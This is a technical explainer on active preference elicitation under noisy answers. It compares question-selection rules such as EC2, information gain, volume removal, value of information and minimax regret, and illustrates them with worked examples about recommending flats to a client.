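The example depends on requiring the agent to be certain of the client's type. Type 1 clients account for 99 of the 100 patterns, so an agent willing to be wrong 1% of the time could assume type 1 without asking anything.

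Golovin and colleagues propose a rule called EC2, short for equivalence class edge cutting. The learner draws a line, or edge, between every two candidates that belong to different groups, and gives it a weight equal to the product of the two candidates' probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two candidates it connects. The learner asks the question it expects to cut the most weight, and stops when no edges are left, because all the remaining candidates then belong to one group.

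The example has 99 edges, each joining the type 2 pattern to one of the type 1 patterns. Either answer to question 100 cuts all 99. Question 1 cuts all 99 if the client gets it wrong, which has a 1% probability, and otherwise cuts only one. Its expected cut is therefore 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.98 edges, so EC2 selects question 100 first.

A learner that tracks only the probabilities of the groups, and picks each question to reduce its uncertainty about them as fast as possible, can ask far more questions than it needs to. Golovin and colleagues show this with a problem that can be adapted to clients and weights. Ten yes-or-no questions would normally identify the right one of 1,024 candidate sets of weights, but half of all clients have misread the scale and answer all ten backwards. One check question shows whether a client has done so, so 11 questions are enough. Taken alone, however,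 neither the check nor any of the ten questions changes the probability of any set of weights, so a learner that looks only one step ahead doesn't choose them. It instead asks questions that each test a single set of weights, which even confused clients answer correctly, and needs more than 500 of them on average. Choosing questions by their value of information, the expected improvement in the final decision, fails for the same reason. EC2 avoids this failure because the check and the ten questions each cut three quarters of the edges, while a question about a single set cuts about 0.3%.

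EC2 needs at most 2 × ln(1/p′) + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy that always reaches the decision a learner would make after asking every question. Here p′ is the probability of the least likely combination of weights and errors. This guarantee is useful when errors come in a few patterns, like a misread scale, but not when every answer can be wrong independently. In that case, with N possible questions, some pattern of answers has a probability of at most 1/2^N, so the factor is at least 1.39 × N + 1, and asking all N questions would meet the guarantee. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that noise can also make it impossible to cut all the edges, even after every question has been answered.

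### The information in an answer

For independent errors it is more practical to keep a probability for each set of weights and measure how much an answer would change these probabilities. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the client picks the first flat with probability p, the entropy of the answer is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in the entropy of the weights when the learner hears the answer. The joint entropy of the weights and the answer is the same whichever the learner finds out first, so we can also calculate the gain from the answer's side:

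information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p(w)).

Here p(w) is the probability that a client with weights w picks the first flat, and p̄ is the average of p(w) over the weights the learner considers possible. The first term measures the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the weights, which comes from the client's errors.

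If the client never errs, the second term is zero. The best question is then the one that splits the candidates evenly, because its answer is the least predictable, and it gains 1 bit. Under the constant-error model, the second term is H(η) for every question, where η is the error rate. This lowers every question's score by the same amount, so an even split is still best for a learner looking one step ahead, but it gains less, for example 0.53 bits if one answer in ten is wrong.

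When the learner is looking for a point on a line, an even split is also best over many steps. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) credits Jedynak and colleagues with proving that always asking at the median of the current belief leaves the least entropy at the end.

Nowak turns the even split into a practical method for independent errors. The learner assumes an error rate r. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every candidate that predicted the answer by 1 − r and the probability of every other candidate by r, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A wrong answer therefore lowers the true candidate's probability but doesn't eliminate it. The next question splits the total probability as evenly as possible. r must lie between the true error rate and one half, so the learner assumes that the client is less reliable than they are. If one answer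 in ten is wrong, Nowak's guarantee is strongest when r is 0.25. Each answer then favours the candidates that predicted it by three to one, whereas Bayes' rule with the true error rate would favour them by nine to one.

Nowak's guarantee applies to a slightly randomised version of this method. For N candidates with linear utilities, the chance of naming the wrong one after n questions is at most

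N × exp(−λn), with λ = ¼ × (1 − 2 × √(η(1 − η)))

at the best r. At η = 0.1, λ is 0.1, so 72 questions are enough to find the right one of 66 candidates with 95% confidence. That's hardly an improvement on repetition, since asking each of 11 questions seven times takes 77 answers. The advantage appears in larger problems, where repetition costs an extra logarithmic factor, as with sorting.

Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013), in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, calculate how few questions any method could manage. The main terms of their lower bound are

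log₂ N / C + log₂(1/δ) / C₁,

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. C is the most information that one answer can carry, 0.53 bits at η = 0.1. C₁ is the average evidence that one answer provides when a single candidate competes with all the others, 2.54 bits. The first term covers the search for the right candidate, and the second covers checking it. For 66 candidates and a 5% chance of failure they add up to about 13 questions, far below Nowak's 72 (although the smaller terms left out here matter at this size).

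Their own rule scores a question by how different the answers would be if a given candidate were true and if one of the others were. It averages this difference over all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and selects the question with the highest average. Information gain makes a similar comparison but includes the candidate itself among the alternatives, so its score for testing a strong favourite shrinks towards zero. Under the new rule, a question that tests a 99% favourite against all the other candidates still scores about 2.5 bits.

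In simulations with ten or fewer candidates and one answer in five wrong, this rule needed fewer questions than Nowak's. Naghshvar and colleagues caution that the difference between the two guarantees could come from a loose analysis of Nowak's method. Their strongest results also require that the learner can split the candidates in any way or place them in order on a line. They leave linear classifiers, which include the problem of finding the weights, for future work.

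### Why a pair of identical options looks ideal

Under the logistic model the second term of the information gain varies from question to question, and splitting evenly is no longer enough. Suppose only two sets of weights are possible and they are equally likely. In one question, the first option is better by 0.1 under one set and worse by 0.1 under the other. In another question, the gaps are 3 and −3. Both questions split the candidates evenly, and each would gain 1 bit if the client never erred. At β = 1, the small gaps gain only 0.0018 bits, because the client picks the better option just 52.5% of the time. The large gaps gain 0.72 bits, about 400 times as much. (For flats, whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, gaps of 0.01 and 0.3 give the same figures at β = 10.)

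A rule that chooses questions only by how unpredictable their answers are ignores this difference. Under that rule, an ideal question would show the client the same flat twice. Nobody can predict which copy they will pick, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the client's weights wouldn't help to predict it, so the second term is also 1 bit and the information gain is zero.

A popular rule in robotics has this weakness. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had people compare simulated driving manoeuvres and chose each question to remove as much volume as possible from the space of weights. With noisy answers no weights are strictly ruled out, so "removal" needs a definition. The learner multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability that someone with those weights would give the answer it heard. The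 total falls below 1, and the rule counts the shortfall as volume removed. For a comparison of two options the expected shortfall is

1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)² = 2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄).

If the client never errs, the expected volume removed is the share of the candidates that the learner expects to discard, and the rule is the same as generalized binary search. If the client can err, the expected volume removed depends only on the average probability p̄. It is greatest when p̄ is one half, even if that is because every candidate predicts a random answer, as happens with two identical flats. After either answer, the learner multiplies every candidate's probability by one half. Under the rule, this counts as removing half the volume, but once the learner rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, its beliefs are the same as before the question.

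The table compares four questions when two sets of weights are equally likely and β is 1.

| Utility gap under each set of weights | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Average entropy once the weights are known (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (identical options) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0018 | 0.50 |
| 3 and −3 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
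| 3 and 1 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Volume removal ranks the first three questions equally and the last one below them, even though the last question provides 40 times as much information as the one with gaps of 0.1 and −0.1.

In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, including Sadigh, proved that a question with identical options always maximises volume removal. (The printed proof averages the squared probabilities, whereas the rule squares the average probabilities, but the conclusion holds either way.) They suggest that the rule had worked in practice because the optimisation software usually got stuck on another question before reaching this useless optimum. Even so, the rule often produced pairs that people could hardly tell apart. *APReL* (2021), a software library that implements several of these rules, describes the same tendency.

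Questions can instead be chosen by information gain, which takes no longer to compute than volume removal. Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast a person would like it to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be ideal. Volume removal might lead it to ask the person to compare 4.9 with 5.1. Comparing 2 with 8 would separate people whose ideal is below 5 from people whose ideal is above 5 just as well. If a person's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from their ideal speed, the second comparison also has a utility gap 30 times as large for everyone, so their answers are much more reliable. In simulations and user studies, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, and people found the questions easier.

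Golovin and colleagues had already found something similar in a simulation of choices between lotteries. The learner had to identify which of four economic theories a simulated person followed, and the person chose according to the logistic model. Picking the question with the least predictable answer did significantly worse than picking questions at random, and so did generalized binary search. Picking questions by information gain did better than picking at random, and a faster approximation of EC2 did better still. When the learner was also unsure about the numerical settings within each theory, information gain did slightly better than the approximation.

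The advantage of information gain depends on the response model. A learner that assumes a constant error rate will calculate the same gain for utility gaps of 0.1 and 3, and may ask about near-ties that the client can't judge. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person. They also account for the effort of answering by subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain. In one version, the penalty is lower for pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to understand, and the learner stops when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty.

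### When the best question has a predictable answer

In the last row of the table, the learner already knows which option is better and asks only to find out by how much. Such a question is useful only if the client sometimes errs, as with flats B and C. Under the logistic model, the learner can predict the answer to the best such question about 92% of the time.

Suppose every street-facing flat on the market is brighter and noisier than its courtyard-facing neighbour, and always by equal amounts. The agent knows that the client cares more about light than quiet, and wants to estimate θ, the difference between the two weights. It can choose only the size s of the difference between the two flats. The utility gap is x = s × θ, the client picks the brighter flat with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), and the Fisher information about θ in one answer is

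(βs)² × p × (1 − p) = (βx)² × p × (1 − p) / θ².

If the agent already has a fairly precise estimate of θ, the information gain is proportional to this quantity, so the same question maximises both. A larger s makes the answer more sensitive to θ, but it also pushes p towards 1, where the answer is almost always the same. To find the best compromise, we take the logarithm of (βx)² × p × (1 − p) and set its derivative with respect to βx to zero:

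2/(βx) + 1 − 2p = 0.

Since 2p − 1 = tanh(βx/2), this is the same as

βx × tanh(βx/2) = 2.

The solution is βx = 2.40, which gives p = 0.917.

For a client with weights of 0.5 on light and 0.3 on quiet, θ is 0.2. If β is 20, the best pair of flats differs by 0.6 on both features. The last column of the table shows roughly how many answers are needed to estimate θ with a standard error of 0.05.

| Difference in light and in quiet | β × utility gap | Client picks the brighter flat | Answers needed |
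|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% | 416 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 77% | 62 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 92% | 36 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 98% | 57 |

Making the flats too similar costs far more than making them too different.

The 92% rule applies when the learner can only make the whole difference between the options larger or smaller. If the learner can instead bring the options closer in utility without making the answer less sensitive to θ, a near-tie is best, because the factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the answer is a toss-up, as shown earlier. Here the learner could do this by adjusting the difference in closeness to work. A pair with a feature difference of (0.67, −1, −0.17) has a utility gap of zero at the client's true weights, and the gap still changes almost as fast as θ does. About six answers would then be enough instead of 36.

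### Choosing a batch in advance

All these rules require the client's answer before the next question can be chosen. This is slow if each choice takes a lot of computing, and it prevents several people from answering at once. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) gives both as reasons to select many questions together.

Bıyık and colleagues' guarantee for information gain fits this setting best. If errors are independent once the weights are known, questions about the weights have diminishing returns, because each answer adds less the more information the learner already has. Repeatedly adding the most informative question then produces a set with at least 63% of the information in the best set of the same size. Choosing three times as many questions this way gives at least 95% of the information in that same best set. The theorem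 they rely on applies to sets chosen before any answers arrive. The misread scale breaks the theorem's assumption of diminishing returns, because one mistake affects many answers and the check question makes all the others more useful.

The statistical theory of optimal design scores the batch as a whole, because the ten questions with the highest individual scores might be ten versions of the same question. A D-optimal design is the batch that maximises the determinant of the total Fisher information, where each answer contributes β² × p(1 − p) × ΔΔᵀ. That batch makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

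Suppose the agent has 30 answers to distribute among the three simple questions, each of which compares a flat that is perfect on one feature and zero on the other two with its reverse. Suppose also that the client is unreliable enough that p(1 − p) is about the same for all three. If we leave out the common factor, asking each question ten times gives a determinant of 1,600. Asking two of them 15 times each gives 1,200, and the region of plausible weights is 15% larger than with ten answers to each question. Asking one question 30 times gives zero, because it leaves one trade-off untested.

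The value of p depends on the weights, which the agent doesn't know yet. At β = 1 this hardly matters. For a client with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the question about light, 0.24 for quiet and 0.23 for closeness. At β = 10 the three values are 0.25, 0.018 and 0.0025. The client would then have a 99.8% chance of rejecting the flat that is perfect only on closeness, and ten answers to that question would give about a tenth as much information as one answer to the question about light. An agent who saw the first few answers would switch to flats that were closer in utility, but one who had fixed all 30 questions in advance would learn little from most of them.

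Fixing the questions in advance loses even more when the client never errs. Seven questions chosen one at a time can produce 128 different sequences of answers. Seven questions fixed in advance correspond to seven lines that divide the triangle of possible weights into at most 29 regions, each with its own sequence of answers.

A compromise is to choose a small batch of questions, collect the answers, update the beliefs and choose another batch. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed approximations that generate these batches quickly. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) selects each batch with a probability model that, like D-optimal design, uses a determinant. The determinant grows with the scores of the individual questions and shrinks as the questions become more alike, so a batch never contains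 the same question twice. The scores in that paper come from volume removal, which gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical options. Bıyık and colleagues note that batch methods of this kind work equally well with information gain.

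## Asking only what the decision needs

A client who wants one flat may need to reveal very little about their weights. If only A, B and C are on the market and the client never errs, one question is enough. B beats C under any weights, so the agent only needs to ask about A and B. The client prefers A, and the agent recommends it. 38% of the triangle of possible weights fits that answer, but A is the best flat under all of them. By contrast, Ge and colleagues' binary search took seven questions to find the weights to within 0.1.

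### What an answer is worth

The expected value of information measures how much an answer should improve the final recommendation:

value of information = average over the answers of (best expected utility after the answer) − best expected utility now.

Suppose the agent considers the same 66 sets of weights as before, all multiples of 0.1, and thinks them equally likely. The average weight on each feature is then one third, which makes A worth 0.500, B 0.567 and C 0.267. The agent would recommend B without asking anything.

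A client who never errs answers "A" under 25 of the 66 candidates, and A is better than B by an average of 0.20 under those 25. The agent switches from B to A if the client answers "A", so the question is worth 25/66 × 0.20 = 0.076.

If one answer in ten is wrong, the agent gains from the switch only 90% of the time when A is better. It also switches by mistake 10% of the time under the 40 candidates that favour B, where B is better by 0.235 on average. The value of the question falls to

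0.9 × 25/66 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 40/66 × 0.235 = 0.054.

The table compares this question with three others. Two of them use invented flats, each with full marks for one feature and none for another. Within each of these two questions, the flats are equally close to work or equally bright.

| Question | Value, noise-free | Value, one answer in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.076 | 0.054 |
| All light or all quiet | 0.071 | 0.050 |
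| All quiet or all closeness | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| B or C | 0 | 0 |

The two questions with invented flats have the same information gain, because the set of 66 candidates is symmetric in the three features. But the question about light and quiet is worth five times as much as the one about quiet and closeness when the client never errs, and eleven times as much when one answer in ten is wrong. A and B differ mainly in light and quiet, so the balance between quiet and closeness has little effect on which flat to recommend.

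If more than about 35% of answers are wrong, asking about A and B is worth nothing. Hearing "A" still makes it more likely that A is the better flat, but not by enough to change the recommendation.

### The best menu is also the best question

Calculating the value of every possible question is slow, because the learner has to find the best recommendation after each possible answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut. If the agent shows the client k flats and the client moves into whichever they pick, the best menu is the set of k flats that maximises the expected utility of the one picked. When the client never errs, this menu is also the most valuable single question with k options.

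An example from their longer paper, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020), shows why. Its five options can be read as flats scored only on light and quiet. The weight on light is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the two weights sum to 1.

| Flat | Light | Quiet | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.550 |
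| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.400 |

Flat 2 is the best single recommendation, but the best menu of two is flats 1 and 4, with an expected utility of 0.674. Flats 3 and 5 make a poor menu, with an expected utility of 0.507. But asking the client to choose between them is nearly as useful as asking about any other pair. A client who picks flat 3 probably cares about quiet, so the agent recommends flat 1. A client who picks flat 5 probably cares about light, so the agent recommends flat 4. These recommendations have an expected utility of 0.673.

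If the agent instead skips the question and offers flats 1 and 4 directly, the client can take whichever flat the agent would have recommended, or the other one if they like it better. They do at least as well as before. Any question can be replaced this way, so the best menu is worth at least as much as the best question.

The reverse also holds, because the agent can use any menu as a question and then recommend the flat the client picked, or a better one if there is one. The best menu therefore has the same value as the best question, and is itself a best question. Some other pairs are equally good questions without being good menus.

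When the client never errs, any single question about invented flats can therefore be replaced by one about real flats that is worth at least as much. An agent who wants to learn the weights themselves may still need invented flats, as in Ge and colleagues' search.

The shortcut saves a lot of computing time. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that, for a set of 506 options, finding the best question directly took two weeks and finding the best menu took two days. A greedy method, which starts with the best single option and adds the one that improves the menu most, took about a second. Query iteration, which repeats the replacement step from the proof until the menu stops changing, took a twentieth of a second. Neither fast method is certain to find the best menu. In the example, the greedy method starts with flat 2 and adds flat 1, which gives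 a menu worth 0.662, while the best menu is worth 0.674.

### What survives when the client errs

Under the constant-error model, the result still holds if we allow menus and questions with fewer than k options. The best menu of *at most* k options is then the best question with at most k options. The argument still works because replacing the flats in a question doesn't change how often the client errs, and the client is still more likely to pick the better flat than the worse one. But adding a flat can now make a menu worse, since the client may pick it by mistake. If 40% of answers are wrong, the best menu of at most two flats from A, B and C is B alone, which means asking the client nothing.

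Under the logistic model, the replacement flats may be closer in utility than the original ones, and the client then confuses them more often. Viappiani and Boutilier limit the damage by calculating how much a client can lose by choosing badly from a pair. With a utility gap of z, the average loss is

z / (1 + exp(βz)).

The expected loss is small when the gap is small, because the flats are nearly as good as each other, and when the gap is large, because errors are rare. It is greatest at z = 1.28/β, where the client errs 22% of the time and loses 0.279/β on average. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that asking the best menu of at most two options as a question loses at most this much expected utility compared with asking the best question. The constant 0.279 grows slowly with menu size, to 0.463 for three options.

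How useful this guarantee is depends on β. At β = 10 the agent gives up at most 0.028, and the question about A and B is worth 0.059. At β = 1 the limit is 0.279, which is more than any question about the three flats could be worth, so the guarantee rules nothing out. In the five-flat example at β = 1, the best menu is flats 1 and 2, but asking about them is worth only 0.005, while the best question, about flats 3 and 4, is worth 0.020.

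Invented options can also become useful again, because exaggerating the differences between two flats reduces errors.

*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) argues that errors often depend on the utility gap. If so, the weaker logistic result is the one that matters in practice.

### Simulations, and looking one step ahead

Viappiani and Boutilier tested their methods on simulated people choosing among 187 real student rentals with ten features. With noise-free comparisons of two rentals, the greedy method found the best one in roughly 10 to 15 questions. With logistic errors and three rentals per question, it needed about 5 questions at β = 20 and 12 at β = 5. On the 506 homes of the Boston housing dataset, with two homes per question and β = 5, the greedy method usually found the best home but got stuck on a worse one in a few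 runs, while query iteration did well.

These conditions favoured the learner, which started with the correct probabilities for the weights. Errors were also rarer than the values of β suggest, because recommended rentals had utilities of around 5, and at β = 5 a utility gap of 1 is enough to make 99% of answers correct. Each result averages only 20 to 30 simulated people.

All these methods calculate a question's value as if it were the last one before the recommendation, so they can underestimate a useful series of questions as worthless. If 40% of answers are wrong, a single answer about A and B is worth nothing, as we saw. But if the agent asks twice, the errors are independent, and it recommends A only when both answers are "A", the two answers together are worth 0.0045. An agent that looks only one step ahead never asks the first question, just as it would never check for Golovin and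 colleagues' misread scale. Planning the whole series would avoid the problem, but Viappiani and Boutilier consider this impractical for all but trivial cases.

One-step rules can still do well over many questions. In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) use the best-menu rule to search for a good option by comparisons. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the expected loss from the final recommendation shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of questions n grows, whereas a popular rival rule can fail to converge. In *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, Wu and Gardner (2026) derive an exact formula for the one-step value of a comparison. Choosing questions by this formula often beat existing rules on their benchmarks, but they also present a case that shows the limitations of this approach.

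### Minimax regret and a single wrong answer

An agent with no sensible way to assign probabilities to the weights can use minimax regret. This method needs only the version space, which is the set of weights that agree with every answer so far. An option's maximum regret is the most utility the client could lose by taking it instead of their best option, under any weights in the version space. The agent recommends the option with the lowest maximum regret.

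Flat 5 has the lowest maximum regret of the five flats, at 0.5. It is not the best flat under any weights, but each of the others could fall more than 0.5 short of the best one. The agent can then choose the question that leaves the lowest maximum regret after the least helpful answer. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best menu is again the best question. Here that menu is flats 1 and 4, and asking the client to choose between them reduces the maximum regret to 0.07 or less.

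A related approach guards against the lowest utility instead of the largest loss. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares the two approaches for learning agents' reward functions and finds that minimising regret leads to much smaller actual losses. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) shows that choosing a set of questions in advance to minimise regret is generally NP-hard.

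The guarantee depends on every answer being right. Suppose the client's true weight on light is 0.1. Flat 1 is worth 0.647 to them and flat 4 is worth 0.10, but they click on flat 4 by mistake. The agent concludes that the weight on light is at least 0.511. Only flats 2 and 4 can be best in that range, so the agent asks the client to choose between them. The client correctly picks flat 2, and the agent concludes that the weight is between 0.511 and 0.667.

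Flat 2 is the best flat throughout this range, so its maximum regret is zero and the agent stops. In fact, flat 2 is worth 0.27 to the client and flat 3 is worth 0.675, so the client loses 0.405. Further questions would not bring the true weight back into the range, because each answer can only shrink the range.

A wrong answer may never produce a contradiction. In one common strategy, the user compares the recommended option with the alternative they could most regret missing. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that either answer always agrees with some of the remaining weights, so the version space never becomes empty. This keeps the calculation consistent, but the agent gets no warning of an error.

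An error this large has a 10% chance if one answer in ten is wrong, but only a 0.4% chance under the logistic model with β = 10. Most errors under the logistic model occur on near-ties. These errors often exclude the true weights by a small margin and do less damage.

### Keeping the true weights in play

With Bayesian updating, the slip doesn't exclude the true weight. If the agent assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, it chooses the same first two questions. After the same two answers, it still gives a 23% probability that the weight on light is below 0.511. The most valuable next question is about flats 1 and 2. When the client correctly picks flat 1, the probability that the weight is below 0.466 rises to 70%, and the agent recommends flat 1. The client now loses only 0.028.

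Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, get a similar effect without probabilities. Their learner draws a few thousand sets of weights at random and counts how many of the client's answers each set contradicts. It treats a set as plausible if its count is within two of the lowest, and it stops when the same option is best under all the plausible sets. The faster of their two versions asks about options that are best under many plausible sets. The other asks about the pair of options that splits the plausible sets most evenly.

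In the five-flat example, the slip counts as one mistake against the true weights, so they remain plausible and the questions continue. If one answer in ten is wrong, the chance that the true weights ever have three more mistakes than a particular rival is at most (1/9)³, or about 0.14%. With no tolerance, one more mistake than the rival would rule them out, and the chance of that could be as high as 11%.

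Escamocher and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 options. One answer in ten was wrong, regardless of the utility gap. The table shows how often each method found the best option, with the average number of questions in brackets.

| Features | Minimax regret | Bayesian updating | Counting mistakes (faster version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% (4.6) | 97% (12.1) | 100% (10.7) |
| 4 | 34% (7.8) | 99% (17.9) | 100% (22.2) |
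| 5 | 34% (11.9) | 97% (26.5) | 97% (30.4) |
| 6 | 28% (16.7) | 100% (35.9) | 100% (35.9) |

With three features, minimax regret uses 4.6 questions on average. The chance of answering that many correctly is about 62%, close to the method's success rate. The other two methods are about equally accurate, but the one that counts mistakes takes 0.04 seconds per question, while Bayesian updating takes 2.6 to 5.5 seconds. The test counts any option except the best as a failure, so it doesn't measure how much utility the simulated people lost.

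Escamocher and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong recommendation approaches zero as the tolerance grows. The proof assumes that errors are independent, that the probability of each error is below some limit under one half, and that the random sample includes weights that would give the same answers as the true ones. The learner doesn't need to be given the error rate, but a tolerance of two is not enough for every client. In a test with four features, the success rate fell to 88% when a quarter of the answers were wrong.

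*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) tests another way to handle inconsistent answers, using online workers. Its method still guards against the lowest utility, but it accepts weights that contradict the answers if the inconsistency stays below a set threshold. Like the tolerance for mistakes, this threshold has to be large enough for the errors the person makes. A client who misjudges the same trade-off in every question can exceed either limit after a few answers.

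## Other ways to put the question

A choice between two options gives the learner at most one bit of information. Showing more options, allowing more answers or timing the response can yield more, but each change of format introduces its own errors.

### Menus and rankings

A client who picks flat A from a menu of A, B and C has answered two comparisons, and one who ranks all three has answered three. With ten flats, a pick settles nine comparisons and a ranking settles all 45. It would take at least 22 two-option questions to guarantee the same ranking, because ten flats can be ordered in 3.6 million ways. If the client never errs, a ranking gives the same information as the separate comparisons, so it saves questions but leaves the same things unidentified.

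The logistic model extends to menus by making the chance of each pick proportional to exp(β × utility). At β = 10, the client picks A 61% of the time, B 37% and C 2%. This formula can mislead the learner when two options are alike. If the menu contains A, B and a flat identical to A next door, the formula predicts that the client picks B 23% of the time, down from 38% when the menu contains A and B alone. But a client who first decides between a bright flat and a quiet one would still pick B 38% of the time and each copy of A 31%. A learner using the formula would conclude that B is the better flat.

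*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compared four formats for a learner that introduces one new option per round. In the pairwise format, the person compares the new option with the winner so far. In the full ranking format, they place it in a growing list. In the third format they rank only the top three, and in the fourth they name the best option and sort the rest into groups. The simulated people had utilities between 0 and 1, with random noise of 0.01 or 0.1 added to each judgement. The pairwise format did worst at both noise levels, and it fell further behind when the noise was high. Full ranking generally did best, but with high noise it had no significant advantage over top-three ranking or grouping.

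Comparing the formats by round favours ranking, because the simulated person judges every option again each time the list grows. Zintgraf and colleagues argue that these extra judgements can't fully explain ranking's advantage, since the pairwise format also levelled off at a lower utility. When they gave 50 online workers one minute per format to choose between job offers, the workers answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 in the other formats. All the formats reached similar utility within that minute.

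The workers still liked ranking best, as did two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam, who used the system to choose settings for a busy area. The experts were satisfied after 8 and 12 rounds of ranking, compared with 22 and 20 pairwise questions. They arrived at the same setting when ranking but at different settings when answering pairwise questions, though two people are too few to show much.

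### "About equal"

Suppose the client never errs but answers "about equal" whenever the utility gap is below 0.1. The agent shows two flats that differ only in light, by 0.3. This question would be useless if the client had to pick a flat. Because they can answer "about equal", they pick the brighter flat only if their weight on light is above one third. Noise-free answers to pairs without a trade-off can therefore narrow down the weights.

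Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, list models with ties from as early as 1960. In one of them, by Rao and Kupper, the person picks A only if it seems better by at least a threshold δ:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(A) − u(B) − δ))).

Swapping A and B gives the probability of answering "B", and the remainder is the probability of answering "about equal". With β = 10 and δ = 0.1, the client answers "A" 38% of the time, "B" 18% and "about equal" 44%. When the client compares A and C, "about equal" falls to 7%.

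The learner has to know how small a difference in utility must be for a person to answer "about equal". If the client in the first example gives that answer only when the difference is below 0.05, picking the brighter flat shows that the weight on light is above one sixth, not one third. People may also choose "about equal" because they have no opinion or want to finish quickly, and a learner that treats these answers as near-ties will underestimate how much the features matter. Sorting options into groups, the format workers liked least in Zintgraf and colleagues' experiment, is similar to calling the options within a group "about equal", but the learner there used only the comparisons between groups and ignored the closeness within them.

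### Slightly better or much better

A graded answer also records how strongly the person prefers an option. Xu and colleagues prove that a learner can recover a ranking more reliably by discarding the grades, even though they seem to help when people disagree. For example, if one person finds A much better than B and another finds B slightly better, the grades seem to break the tie in favour of A.

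In their model, an answer is a whole number from −K to K, excluding zero. Its sign shows which option the person prefers, and the probability of each answer k is proportional to

exp(φ(sign(k) × utility gap) + ψ(k)),

where φ increases with the gap and ψ(k) makes some grades more common than others. The gap affects only the sign. A client who picks A is therefore as likely to call it "much better" than B as "much better" than C. The learner adds up the answers and puts the option with the higher total first, so the grades contribute only noise.

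Suppose the client picks A over B 62% of the time and calls half of their preferences slight and half strong. A slight preference is worth 1 point and a strong one 2. To be equally reliable, a learner that adds up the points needs about 12% more answers than one that only counts choices. With five grades in each direction, and stronger grades never more common than weaker ones, the learner that adds up points could need up to 56% more answers when the two options are close. Under both methods, the probability of a wrong ranking falls exponentially with the number of answers, but it falls faster when the learner only counts choices.

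The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that grades are unrelated to the utility gap. If people say "much better" more often when the gap is larger, a learner with the right model can learn from the grades. The small retest described earlier suggests that they do, since people repeated "much better" judgements more often than "slightly better" ones.

Xu and colleagues also tested the two methods on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, treating the difference between a user's ratings of two films as a graded comparison. Counting how many users preferred each film predicted held-out comparisons significantly better than adding up the differences. But the test scored only the direction of each preference, which suits a majority count. If 60% of users rate one film a point higher and the rest rate it three points lower, the count predicts most users' preferences correctly, while the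 sum favours the other film. The test doesn't measure which film would give users more enjoyment in total.

### Response times

At β = 10, the client picks A over C 97% of the time and would almost never pick C over a perfect flat. When a choice is nearly certain, seeing which option the client picks gives little information about the size of the utility gap. Response time can give more, because people usually decide faster when one option is much better.

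The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes a choice as a gradual accumulation of evidence. In the version that Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use, the evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the utility gap, with random fluctuations along the way. The person answers when the total reaches a for one option or −a for the other. Their choices follow the logistic model with β = 2a, and the average decision time is

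a × tanh(a × gap) / gap,

or a² if the gap is zero. When a = 1, the gap equals the average answer, scored as +1 or −1, divided by the average time. The table uses their formulas to show roughly how many answers would estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2.

| Utility gap | Picks the better option | Average time | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
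| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 60 | 33 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 354 | 52 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 18,600 | 100 |

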